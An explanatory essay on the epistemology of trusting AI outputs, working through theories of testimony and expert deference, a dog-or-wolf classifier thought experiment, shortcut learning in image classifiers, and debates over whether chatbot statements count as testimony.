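# Evaluating the reasons for belief that AI systems supply

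## Reasons for belief, testimony and epistemic authority

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and people's reasons for their beliefs. Social epistemology, one part of it, studies what people learn from others, such as doctors, teachers, newspapers and passers-by. People now also learn from AI chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots as rivals to search engines for questions that call for synthesis, and ask on what basis anyone should trust what they produce. Philosophers developed most of the concepts for answering that question before chatbots existed, with human speakers in mind.

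A patient with a sore back already takes paracetamol and wants to add ibuprofen. She asks a chatbot whether she can take both. The reply is that she can, since the combination is safe for most adults at normal doses, and she believes it. Does she have a good reason to believe it?

### What moves a believer and what supports a belief

A reason for belief is a consideration that counts in favour of a claim being true. In everyday speech, "reason" also covers whatever caused a belief, which is often different from what supports it. Suppose the patient believes the reply because it came at once, sounded confident and was what she hoped to read. Those are her explanatory reasons, the facts that led her to the belief. A justificatory reason is one that supports the belief, whether or not it influenced her. Trials in which patients took both drugs without harm would be one, even though she has never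 seen them.

Sometimes a single fact both explains a belief and gives it some support, as when she believes the reply because the chatbot's earlier answers about medicines matched her pharmacist's. The difference between explaining and supporting is greatest when the believer is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but she was faithful, so her supposed infidelity could not count in favour of anything. *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe* (Babushkina, 2025) applies the distinction to a person who adopts an animal that an AI system has classified as a dog. "I thought it was a dog" explains the adoption but does not show whether the person had good grounds for thinking so.

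Support for a belief can also be of two kinds. The patient might have evidence for the claim itself, such as data on how the drugs act in the body, or evidence that her source is reliable, which isn't directly about the drugs. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that only the first kind is evidence for the claim, for two reasons. The case for the drugs' safety doesn't get stronger when the patient learns that pharmacologists have established it, and a chain of people who cite one another has to end with somebody who did the research.

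This is a strict use of the word "evidence". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats an expert's opinion as evidence for the person who hears it, provided the expert is more likely to hold that opinion if it is true than if it is false. Goldman's usage seems better for the patient's case, since it is hard to see why she should act on the chatbot's reply unless it made the claim more probable given what she knows. But Hardwig's point about chains still holds on Goldman's usage. The chatbot has run no trials, so if nobody had studied the drug combination, its good record on other drugs would be a poor guide to its reliability on this one.

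### Testimony and the right to believe it

Testimony is any statement, formal or casual, by which one party tells another that something is so. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume as saying that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Hardly anyone denies that testimony gives people knowledge, but people disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe the speaker.

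Reductionism, Hume's side of the debate, holds that a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking testimony reliable, and that those grounds cannot themselves rest on more testimony. Trust then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because the hearer hears the report, remembers that such reports have usually turned out true, and infers that this one probably is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separates a global version, which asks for evidence that people in general tell the truth, from a local one, which asks for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. The global version is hard to satisfy, because nobody can check testimony about history or medicine on a large scale without relying on further testimony. The local version is easier to satisfy, but it seems to rule out some cases where trust looks justified. A three-year-old has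 no independent grounds for trusting a parent. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, but still seems justified in following the directions.

Non-reductionism, the opposing view, goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid. It holds that a hearer may believe what a speaker says by default, unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely to be true. Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when to withhold trust. Critics commonly object that the view permits gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, yet it would be odd to believe it.

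A first-time chatbot user is arguably closer to the finder of the notebook than to Reid's hearer. The text is fluent, but the user has no idea how accurate its source usually is. Reid's appeal to human nature does not obviously help, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can give testimony at all. Most users now know more, having seen chatbots get things right and heard that they also make things up. Goldman points out that, whichever side is correct about the starting point, what a hearer learns about the speaker can make a massive difference. If a passer-by utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, the speaker deserves belief if the hearer recognises a mathematics professor, but not if the speaker is nine years old.

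One compromise position, Lackey's, requires the hearer to have grounds good enough to make trust not irrational and the speaker to be reliable in fact. The patient would then need modest experience of the chatbot on medical questions, and the chatbot would have to be reliable on those questions, which she cannot establish by introspection.

### Two kinds of defeater

Both sides agree that new information can take away a hearer's right to believe. Philosophers call such information a defeater, and it works in one of two ways.

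Evidence may also count against the claim. The patient, who has kidney disease, opens the ibuprofen box and finds a leaflet that warns people with her condition against taking the drug. She now has a reason to think the combination is unsafe for her.

Evidence may also count against the source of a belief. A patient who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen scrolls up and sees that her phone had autocorrected the drug's name, so the answer was about a different medicine. This removes the support she thought she had, but it doesn't suggest that ibuprofen is dangerous. In Goldman's example, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and listens to someone describe the passing traffic, then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still be right, but the driver no longer has a reason to believe them.

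After reading the leaflet, the patient should lean towards "no", but after noticing the wrong drug name she should suspend judgment, believing neither that the combination is safe nor that it is unsafe, until she has asked again. Defeaters can also lose their force. If the corrected name turns out to be a brand of ibuprofen, the original answer stands.

### Hardwig on depending on experts

Hardwig's 1985 paper gives the classic argument against the advice to check for oneself.

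1. Everyone believes far more than they could ever gather evidence for. Time is short, much of the evidence takes long training to understand, and some people lack the talent for the training.
2. For many of these beliefs, somebody else has carried out the inquiry, and the believer has good reason to think so.
3. If such beliefs were irrational all the same, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. Worse, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence.
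4. That is absurd, so good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons can make a belief rational.

Scientists, like everyone else, rely on evidence that other people hold. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know the result without holding all the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

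Hardwig also argues that a layperson who insists on independent judgment in expert matters ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality sometimes consists in *not* thinking for oneself. Patients, for example, should not diagnose themselves, even if they "read up some" first. Hardwig allows the layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, the layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis.

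The argument for depending on experts is hard to reject, but it helps much less in deciding which experts to trust. Hardwig admits that a layperson would catch only the more obvious quacks, and later calls trust in experts "blind".

### Goldman on choosing between experts

Goldman thinks a novice can do better than blind trust. In the 2001 paper, Goldman considers a novice who cannot judge the subject directly and faces two putative experts with conflicting views. The patient would be in that position if the chatbot approved the combination and a health website advised against it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice decide which one to trust.

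When two experts disagree, a patient usually cannot judge the premises of their arguments, because those belong to the specialists' field. She can sometimes judge how well they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because coaching and practice can produce them without knowledge. Chatbots give users plenty of arguments, but they reply quickly and smoothly about nearly everything, so speed and smoothness hardly help users tell their good answers from their bad ones.

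Agreement from other experts adds support only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose a source calls a drug combination safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 30% of the time when it is not. Its "yes" is three times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises a 50% starting belief to 75%. A second source with the same accuracy that reached the same answer separately raises the belief to 90%, while one that merely repeats the first leaves it at 75%. In Goldman's analysis, the second source's agreement adds support only if that source is likelier to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. The patient can easily consult a second chatbot, but her pharmacist is a better check because two chatbots that learned from the same web pages may share the same error.

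A patient asking about drug interactions can judge a source by other experts' appraisals of it, including credentials. Her pharmacist has a licence. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a published test of its accuracy on drug interactions, which she could look for but probably hasn't.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. The patient may know that a company earns money from the chatbot, but she can rarely tell whether that has affected a particular answer.

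Track records may be the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view, because claims that only a specialist can assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A chatbot user can collect such a record for recipes or spreadsheet formulas. This is harder for drug safety, where one evening without ill effects is weak evidence of safety because many harms are rare or slow to appear. The developer may also replace the model behind the chatbot, which leaves the user with a record of a model she no longer uses.

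So the user has plenty of the evidence that is easiest to fake but less of the most valuable evidence. She can partly make up for this, mainly by checking answers against a source that got its information elsewhere.

### Experts and epistemic authorities

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. This standard is partly absolute, so if most people hold many false beliefs about medicine, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert.

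Epistemic authority is relative to a person. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which requires that the source be in a much better position than the person to get at the truth in some domain, that it be able and prepared to help, and that the person correctly recognise this. A pharmacist is an expert on drug interactions and an authority for a patient, but not for a colleague who knows just as much. The patient's niece, a second-year pharmacy student, may be an authority for her without being an expert. Popowicz (2019), in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, also treats authority as superiority relative to another person, but bases it more on skill at a kind of inquiry than on having many true beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons (preemption)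 or be weighed alongside them.

Perceived authority is the weight that users give a source, whether or not its reliability justifies that weight. If the patient would have believed the chatbot whatever it answered, its perceived authority for her is high, but it may or may not actually be an authority.

### How a language model reaches an answer

The chatbot runs on a language model. Developers train the model to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, then adjust it further to make its replies more useful. Marchal and colleagues explain that training stores a great deal of information about the world in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. To answer the patient, the model turns her question into numbers, runs them through its parameters and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats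 until the reply is complete. Some chatbots also search the web first and add the pages they find to the model's input.

As a result, users cannot follow how the system gets from input to output. Babushkina notes that people usually mean this opacity when they call an AI system a "black box". No single parameter holds the fact about ibuprofen, and the parameters do not record which textbook or forum post it came from. A pharmacist's reasoning may also be opaque to the patient, but another pharmacist could follow it. Lange observes that human experts share a framework within which others can partly reconstruct their reasons. By contrast, even the engineers who built a large language model can trace only parts of the computation behind a given reply.

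## The argument that users must evaluate what an AI tells them

A patient who cannot follow how a chatbot reached its answer still has to decide whether to take ibuprofen. Babushkina argues that anyone in that position has a duty to ask, before acting, whether the AI's output is a good reason to believe anything about the world. Her argument depends on a hypothetical case that is simpler than the patient's because the person deciding has no other evidence.

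### The dog-or-wolf case

A parent is deciding whether to adopt a family pet that may be a dog or a wolf. The parent can't see the animal or a picture of it, and the only help comes from an AI system called BCSE ("Best Classification System Ever"), which analyzes a photograph of the animal and returns a figure such as "85% dog". The system has a high reported success rate.

The parent doesn't know that this success rate holds only for photographs composed like the ones the developers trained the system on. Every wolf in those photographs stood in snow, so the system came to rely on the snow to identify wolves. It may classify a wolf on grass as a dog. If the parent takes that wolf home, a child may get hurt, and someone may have to put the animal down.

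Babushkina sets out the parent's decision three times:

1. If the animal is a dog, the parent adopts it. If it is a wolf, the parent does not.
2. If the parent is right that it is a dog, the parent has a good reason to adopt it. If the parent is wrong, there is no such reason.
3. If the output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, the parent has a good reason to adopt it. If not, the parent doesn't have enough to choose either way.

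A rule about what the animal is, though correct, is useless to someone who cannot see it. A rule about whether the parent is right takes the parent's belief into account, but a mistaken belief about the animal feels the same as a correct one. Only a rule about the output gives the parent something to investigate.

That version also changes what the parent should do when the answer is no. Learning that the animal is a wolf is a reason to leave it at the shelter for good. If the parent learns only that the classifier is bad, they should suspend judgment, like the patient who noticed the wrong drug name, and leave the animal at the shelter until somebody has looked at it.

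Babushkina gives no threshold for how good the reason has to be. An output that makes it 95% likely that the animal is a dog is a good reason to believe that it is one, but arguably a poor reason to leave it alone with a toddler, given a 1-in-20 chance that it is a wolf. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both adopting a pet and captioning a photograph.

### From blame to prevention

The argument behind the case has roughly these steps:

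1. Whoever makes a decision is answerable for the avoidable harm that results from it.
2. Taking this seriously means trying to prevent the harm, and so examining the grounds of the decision while it can still change.
3. When a person decides with an AI's help, the AI's output is a key ground of the decision.
4. The output supports the decision only if it is a good reason to believe the relevant fact, here that the animal is a dog.
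5. So the person must ask, before acting, whether the output is a good reason to believe it.

Babushkina thinks most writing on AI and responsibility concentrates on what happens after people act rather than on the need to examine their grounds first, though that need may sound obvious. Its questions are who deserves blame for a harm, whether a machine can be a moral agent, and how to divide responsibility between users and programmers. A parent who thought this way would wonder whether an attack by the wolf would really be the parent's fault, since the BCSE had recommended it.

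Even an admirable answer to that question can leave the children in danger. The parent might be ready to take the blame, pay the shelter's costs and live with the guilt, but still do nothing to find out what the animal is. Babushkina wants the parent to ask how to avoid bringing a wolf home. Before the decision, the harm is only a possibility, and the parent can still change course.

The two attitudes are probably closer than she makes them sound, since people who expect blame often take precautions. But the prospect of blame is a weaker incentive when people can blame a machine instead. *Are We Justified Attributing a Mistake in Diagnosis to an AI Diagnostic System?* argues that blaming the machine is misguided, because a tool that fails has not made a mistake in the sense that matters for responsibility. It makes more sense to blame the company that sold the BCSE, since it also made decisions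 and the premise about answerability covers them, but the parent still shares the blame.

Babushkina calls the resulting duty moral, rational and epistemic at once. It is moral because other people depend on the outcome. She leaves open whether the parent owes it to those at risk, to everyone whom morality protects (a Kantian answer), or to the parent's own self as a moral agent (an answer she takes from the philosopher F. H. Bradley). The duty is rational because a parent who doesn't assess the reasons is letting something else, such as hope or faith, settle the matter. It is epistemic because it concerns grounds for belief and includes reasonable precautions against being deceived. If the animal turns out to be a dog after all, nobody gets hurt, but a parent who never asked has still reasoned badly and risked the children's safety.

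### Why a high success rate is not enough

Suppose the developers test the BCSE on 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of wolves. Snow appears in 475 of the wolf photographs and 25 of the dog photographs. The system outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow and "dog" whenever there is none, so it is right 950 times, and the developers report 95% accuracy.

A shelter has 100 wolf-like animals, of which 80 are dogs and 20 are wolves. Before consulting the BCSE, a parent who knows this should put the odds of a dog at 4 to 1. An output of "dog" then changes the odds as follows:

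odds after = odds before × (share of dogs labelled "dog" ÷ share of wolves labelled "dog")

On the test photographs the multiplier is 95% ÷ 5%, or 19. If the parent uses that number, the odds rise to 76 to 1 and the chance of a wolf falls to about 1.3%.

But the shelter photographs every animal indoors, on a dark floor. None of the pictures contains snow, so the BCSE outputs "dog" for all 100 animals, including the 20 wolves. The multiplier is now 100% ÷ 100%, or 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the chance of a wolf is still 20%, about fifteen times what the parent believes.

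A system that relies on snow can still be useful. If the pictures came from the same sort of places as the test photographs, the absence of snow would be evidence of a dog, and the output would reflect that evidence. The output becomes worthless when snow is no longer correlated with wolves, as happens indoors. The parent needs to know the system's accuracy on photographs like this one, which the 95% figure doesn't provide.

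*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier like this, deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow in the background. On 60 further photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

Medical systems have picked up similar cues by accident. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air, so drains and collapsed lungs often appear together in many X-ray collections. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a system for detecting collapsed lungs did far worse on patients without drains than it did overall. Those patients most need the diagnosis, because the others are already receiving treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts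 in Medical Images* (2022) gives the scores as 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the system always ranks sick patients above healthy ones. So for a patient without a drain, the output was weaker evidence than the overall score would suggest, though much better than the BCSE's indoors.

Newer systems may depend less on the drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. It scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, but it was overconfident in its predictions. The small gap is also hard to interpret, because three of the five images the researchers inspected contained drains that the labels had missed.

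General-purpose models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks of visual questions. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1, kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six medical datasets, cautions that such results do not mean that models never use images. But a hospital that knows only a model's score can't tell how much of it depended on the X-rays.

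### Three objections

Someone may ask a chatbot about spelling, recipes and film plots many times a day. Evaluating every answer would take more time than the chatbot saves, and Hardwig's argument for relying on experts began from the fact that nobody has time to check most of what they believe. Babushkina mentions a reviewer who raised a version of this worry, pointing out that habits and social scripts also shape decisions and asking where the duty to evaluate such influences ends. She replies that AI is unique because it takes over parts of decision-making in previously unknown ways. Her reply gives users a reason to be careful with AI but doesn't establish how careful they should be.

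The premise about avoidable harm is stronger. A mistake about a film's plot harms nobody, so the duty barely applies to it, and in general a check has to be worth the effort. The parent also doesn't have to repeat the check for every animal, because somebody could test the BCSE once on the shelter's own photographs and then rely on it there.

*Caveat usor* (2023), whose title means "let the user beware", defends a milder duty. It argues that users should be disposed to notice signs that a system is unreliable but should not actively search for them, because searching would be incompatible with trust. This seems about right for a system that somebody has already tested under the relevant conditions. The milder duty would not have protected the parent, because a single output of "dog" contains no sign that the system is unreliable.

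Another objection is that the duty to evaluate never ends. Suppose the parent asks a vet whether the BCSE is reliable. The vet's opinion is now a key ground of the decision, so the parent must evaluate the vet, and then whoever vouches for the vet. If every ground must be evaluated, nobody can finish. But the same regress could arise for all testimony, and reductionists and non-reductionists each have an account of where evaluation can stop. Babushkina's argument requires only that it can't stop at the BCSE's output, and the snow problem is good evidence for that.

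Some checks are also more likely than others to catch an error. A second classifier trained on the same photographs, like the patient's second chatbot, would probably repeat the first one's error, but a vet who examines the animal probably would not.

The hardest objection for Babushkina is that the parent lacks the expertise to inspect a neural network, and it seems unfair to impose a duty that someone cannot fulfill. A critic might add that the parent could not have avoided a harm they could not have foreseen, so the premise about answerability doesn't apply. Babushkina can reply that a parent who can't assess the output can still decline to act on it and look for confirmation elsewhere. That takes time but no expertise. An animal can usually wait at a shelter, but a patient with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait for a second opinion. When delay is dangerous too, acting on weak evidence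 may be the responsible choice.

People can also evaluate a system without understanding how it works. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) applies the distinction between motivating and justifying reasons to AI systems, and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if they cannot explain it. For example, the parent could ask what sort of photographs the developers tested the system on and whether the shelter's photographs look similar. Anyone can understand the answer, but they may not think to ask.

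The husky experiment gives some idea of how often people with training notice that a classifier may be relying on the wrong cue. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 named snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 named the cue. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Even so, more than half of a well-prepared group missed the snow at first. An ordinary parent would need help from people who know what was in the training photographs, so part of the duty falls on the developers.

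### Luck and the need for a further check

Babushkina goes further than saying that users should evaluate outputs, and claims that a belief formed from the output of a deep neural network is not knowledge, because it is largely luck when the belief is correct. She compares relying on the BCSE to asking a random person in the street or flipping a coin, which may give the right answer but cannot guarantee it.

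This is correct for the indoor photographs. The output is right for 80 of the 100 animals only because 80 of them are dogs, and labelling every animal "dog" would be right equally often. The general claim is harder to accept. A coin lands heads as often for wolves as for dogs, but a classifier that responded to the animals' own features might label 95% of dogs and only 5% of wolves "dog". Its output could still be wrong, but so could a pharmacist's advice.

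She also argues that AI does not aim at truth, since a neural network only measures how well new data fit a pattern drawn from old data. That doesn't establish luck either. A thermometer has no aims, but its reading is good evidence because it changes with the temperature.

Her remarks about other fallible methods contain a better argument. People can normally state the conditions under which those methods work, but the parent can't do this for the BCSE. Even if the system did respond to muzzles and legs, the parent would have believed it just as readily if it had responded to snow. From the parent's point of view, having a good classifier was luck. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, would answer that the parent doesn't need to know why the process works.

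Babushkina concludes that for responsible decisions AI "should never be employed without additional truth-validating methods". This is much more reasonable as a rule about systems than as a rule for each output. Somebody could validate the classifier on indoor photographs, and the parent could then rely on its result. Validating every output would defeat much of the purpose of using AI, since the shelter hardly needs the BCSE if a vet has to examine every animal anyway. Babushkina also qualifies her "never" by allowing a parent to proceed without confirmation, provided that the parent accepts the epistemic and moral risk.

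### Coeckelbergh on control over one's beliefs

Babushkina assumes that users keep enough control to carry out this duty. In her view, they remain free and can get the relevant information, so they may be to blame if their judgment deteriorates, unless someone deceives or forces them. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is more worried about how much control users keep in practice. Epistemic agency is people's control over forming and revising their beliefs, and Coeckelbergh argues that AI can make it harder to exercise without taking it away.

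Coeckelbergh's main example, adapted from the philosopher Patrick Bondy, is Claire, a white woman who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior. She then learns that no scientific evidence supports this and wants to change her mind. AI could hinder her by helping a propagandist target her, or by keeping her in an epistemic bubble, a social setting that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. It could also keep giving her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, which she might take as support for her old belief although they show no causal link.

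Claire is still free to give up the belief. Coeckelbergh compares her situation to a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them, as when a supermarket puts organic food in a prominent place. She can keep the old belief without effort, but revising it takes work, especially because it is part of the story she tells about who she is.

Babushkina's question would help Claire with the statistics. The correlation may be accurate, but it is a bad reason to believe in white superiority, much as snow in the background is a bad reason to believe that an animal is a wolf. The question helps much less with the bubble, because Claire could carefully evaluate every item that reaches her and still never learn what the system had left out. She needs other sources to find that out, so Coeckelbergh recommends educating people to use a variety of them and regulating companies and states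 that use AI to manipulate beliefs. Coeckelbergh thinks these measures will succeed only as part of wider efforts against inequalities of power.

Claire's story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often AI has these effects or how large they are. AI could also have the opposite effect. Coeckelbergh grants that the internet has expanded epistemic agency in some respects by making information easier to get. If Claire wanted to change her mind, she could ask a chatbot for the evidence against her old belief.

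## Whether a machine's statement can be a reason to believe

Suppose Claire does ask, and the chatbot replies that no scientific evidence supports white superiority. If a geneticist had written her that sentence, it would be testimony, and she could believe it on the geneticist's word. Philosophers disagree about whether the same sentence from a chatbot is testimony, and about whether it has to be testimony to give her a reason to believe it.

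### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until some person takes responsibility for it. They start from the view, shared by most writers on AI ethics, that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They explain this by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. A reader can reject this explanation and still accept their argument, which depends only on the view that machines can't be held responsible.

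The other premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something creates commitments. A person who claims that an object is pure copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and give reasons if somebody challenges the claim. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to and doesn't really mean them.

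Put together, the argument runs:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines cannot take responsibility for anything.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that nobody has asserted is, by itself, no reason for belief.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady call this acceptance "vouching". The testimony gap arises when nobody can or will vouch. They think this problem has gone largely unnoticed because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

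A thermometer is an awkward case for this argument. A kitchen thermometer that reads 21°C asserts nothing, yet people who look at it seem to have an excellent reason to believe that the room is at about 21°C. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably reply along the lines of what they write about another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer that something red is present, because the squawk is correlated with red things, as a photocell's output would be. But the listener draws that inference and is responsible for it. On this account, people who trust the thermometer are relying on a correlation, and usually also on the company that calibrated it.

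Suppose a chatbot is right 99 times in 100 on yes-or-no questions about drug combinations, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the patient starts at even odds, a "yes" takes her to 99 to 1. Suppose also that the company behind the chatbot has gone bankrupt, and the only evidence of its accuracy is a long record of answers that the patient has checked herself. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that she is now vouching for the chatbot. They accept that a person may form beliefs from a machine's outputs after watching them over time and concluding that they track something. They even allow that observed reliability may be enough without an explanation of how the machine works, if the observer's peers consider the observer a sound judge.

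This concession seems to undermine the fourth step. If the record makes the answer probable, the record and the answer together are a reason for belief, and the patient's willingness to take responsibility for the answer doesn't make it any more probable. A manufacturer's signature would make it more probable only if manufacturers tended to sign for accurate machines.

The argument is more convincing as an account of what further conclusions people can draw from an output. A pharmacist who tells a patient that a drug combination is safe is committed to what follows from that, and must withdraw something if a later statement conflicts with it. A chatbot's record on yes-or-no questions is not evidence about how well it answers follow-up questions, so the patient would need a separate record for those. Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT could already state that red things are coloured, but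 object that it cannot stop when a light turns red or bear responsibility for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the objection has to rest mainly on responsibility.

The difference between excusing a belief and justifying it matters more when something goes wrong. A doctor who passes on a machine's mistaken diagnosis and later pleads that "the machine said so" has excused the belief without justifying it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they had no means of verifying. Making doctors sign for every AI diagnosis gives a hospital someone to blame for errors, without giving anyone more reason to believe the diagnoses.

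### Treating the output as a reading

If a correlation is enough for the parrot and the photocell, perhaps a chatbot's answer is also just an instrument reading, and the user should evaluate the device. According to *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024), the philosopher Ernest Sosa requires that an instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past success or the word of others. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) summarizes Keith Lehrer's stricter view, which requires users to be able to defend their trust in the instrument against possible objections. Freiman criticizes this view for leaving unclear how much users must know about the instrument's inner workings, which would be a serious problem for anyone using a language model.

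The instrument view involves no claims about a chatbot's mind, and it suits the classifier in the dog-or-wolf case very well. Freiman objects that philosophers designed it for gauges and indicator lights. It covers the device and the user's eyesight but leaves out the content of what the user reads, and a chatbot's sentences may be about anything. A fuel gauge shows one quantity, and the fuel in the tank moves the needle. A chatbot has no such single link to the world, so checking its answers about spreadsheet formulas doesn't show whether its answers about ibuprofen are reliable.

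Iizuka replies that people always interpret instruments, even simple ones. Freiman and Miller (2020) had objected in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that no clock is perfectly accurate, so strictly speaking none is reliable. But hardly anyone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock believes that it is exactly that time. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and when it shows 1:55, knows that it is about 1:45. On this view, an instrument needs a stable relation between its output and the world, so a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless.

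A chatbot's sentences, like the fast clock, can be useful to someone who knows how they tend to be wrong. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese as *haiboku*, which means losing, when the standard term is *sokyaku*. A user who knows this can replace the word and get a good translation from a translator that is often wrong. Users can also find such errors by repeating a question with small changes, which would be rude to do to a person, and share what they find with other users of the same system.

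This is a good description of how skilled users work with a flawed tool, and it applies beyond the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It helps the patient much less, because a wrong answer about ibuprofen contains no recurring wrong word for her to replace. She can't correct for errors unless they follow a pattern she knows.

### Machine testimony

The patient reads the chatbot's reply and believes it, without interpreting it as she would an instrument reading. Iizuka compares asking a friend who the 39th US president was with asking ChatGPT, and getting "Jimmy Carter" both times. The philosopher Christopher Green, whose argument Iizuka summarizes, would count ChatGPT's answer as testimony, like the friend's, if the hearer's state of knowledge, the content, the abilities the hearer uses and the way it feels are the same in both cases.

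People's habits fit this view. Petruzella (2026) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already evaluate AI outputs for truth, challenge them and cite them as sources. Petruzella objects that the same people dismiss those outputs as testimony only when the subject is the inner states of AI systems, and have no principled reason for the exception.

The obvious objection to Green is that a chatbot's statement and a person's can seem the same to the hearer and still differ. Most theories of testimony require the speaker to have something that chatbots probably lack, such as a belief, an intention to inform or responsibility for the statement. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, argues that readers care, perhaps primarily, about the mind that produced the words. This seems right for an apology, which means little if the speaker isn't sorry, but it is less convincing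 for information about a drug interaction, where the patient mainly wants to know how the drugs will affect her.

Some philosophers look for a middle category. Freiman and Miller use the notion of quasi-testimony to allow that devices can testify under some conditions, without equating devices with people. Freiman later proposed "technology-based beliefs", a separate class for beliefs that come from a non-human source but have content expressed in language. Iizuka points out that the proposal doesn't yet specify when such beliefs are justified.

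Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, makes a similar complaint about new definitions in general and adds that they can exclude the wrong cases. For example, Freiman's more recent concept of "AI-testimony" requires that no human be directly involved in producing the output. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one. The professor realizes that a language model wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony because the student chose it.

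Bell recommends leaving the definition of testimony alone and *modelling* the AI as a human testifier, much as a scientist uses a model to study something else. Adapting conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, Bell allows a conclusion about human speakers to carry over to an AI on three conditions:

- The two share observable features, such as a track record.
- In the human case, the conclusion depends on those features.
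- No known difference between people and AI systems breaks that dependence.

Goldman advises looking at track records, biases and independent agreement because these bear on which source is likely to be right. The same is true for chatbots, so Bell thinks the advice also applies to choosing between two chatbots that disagree.

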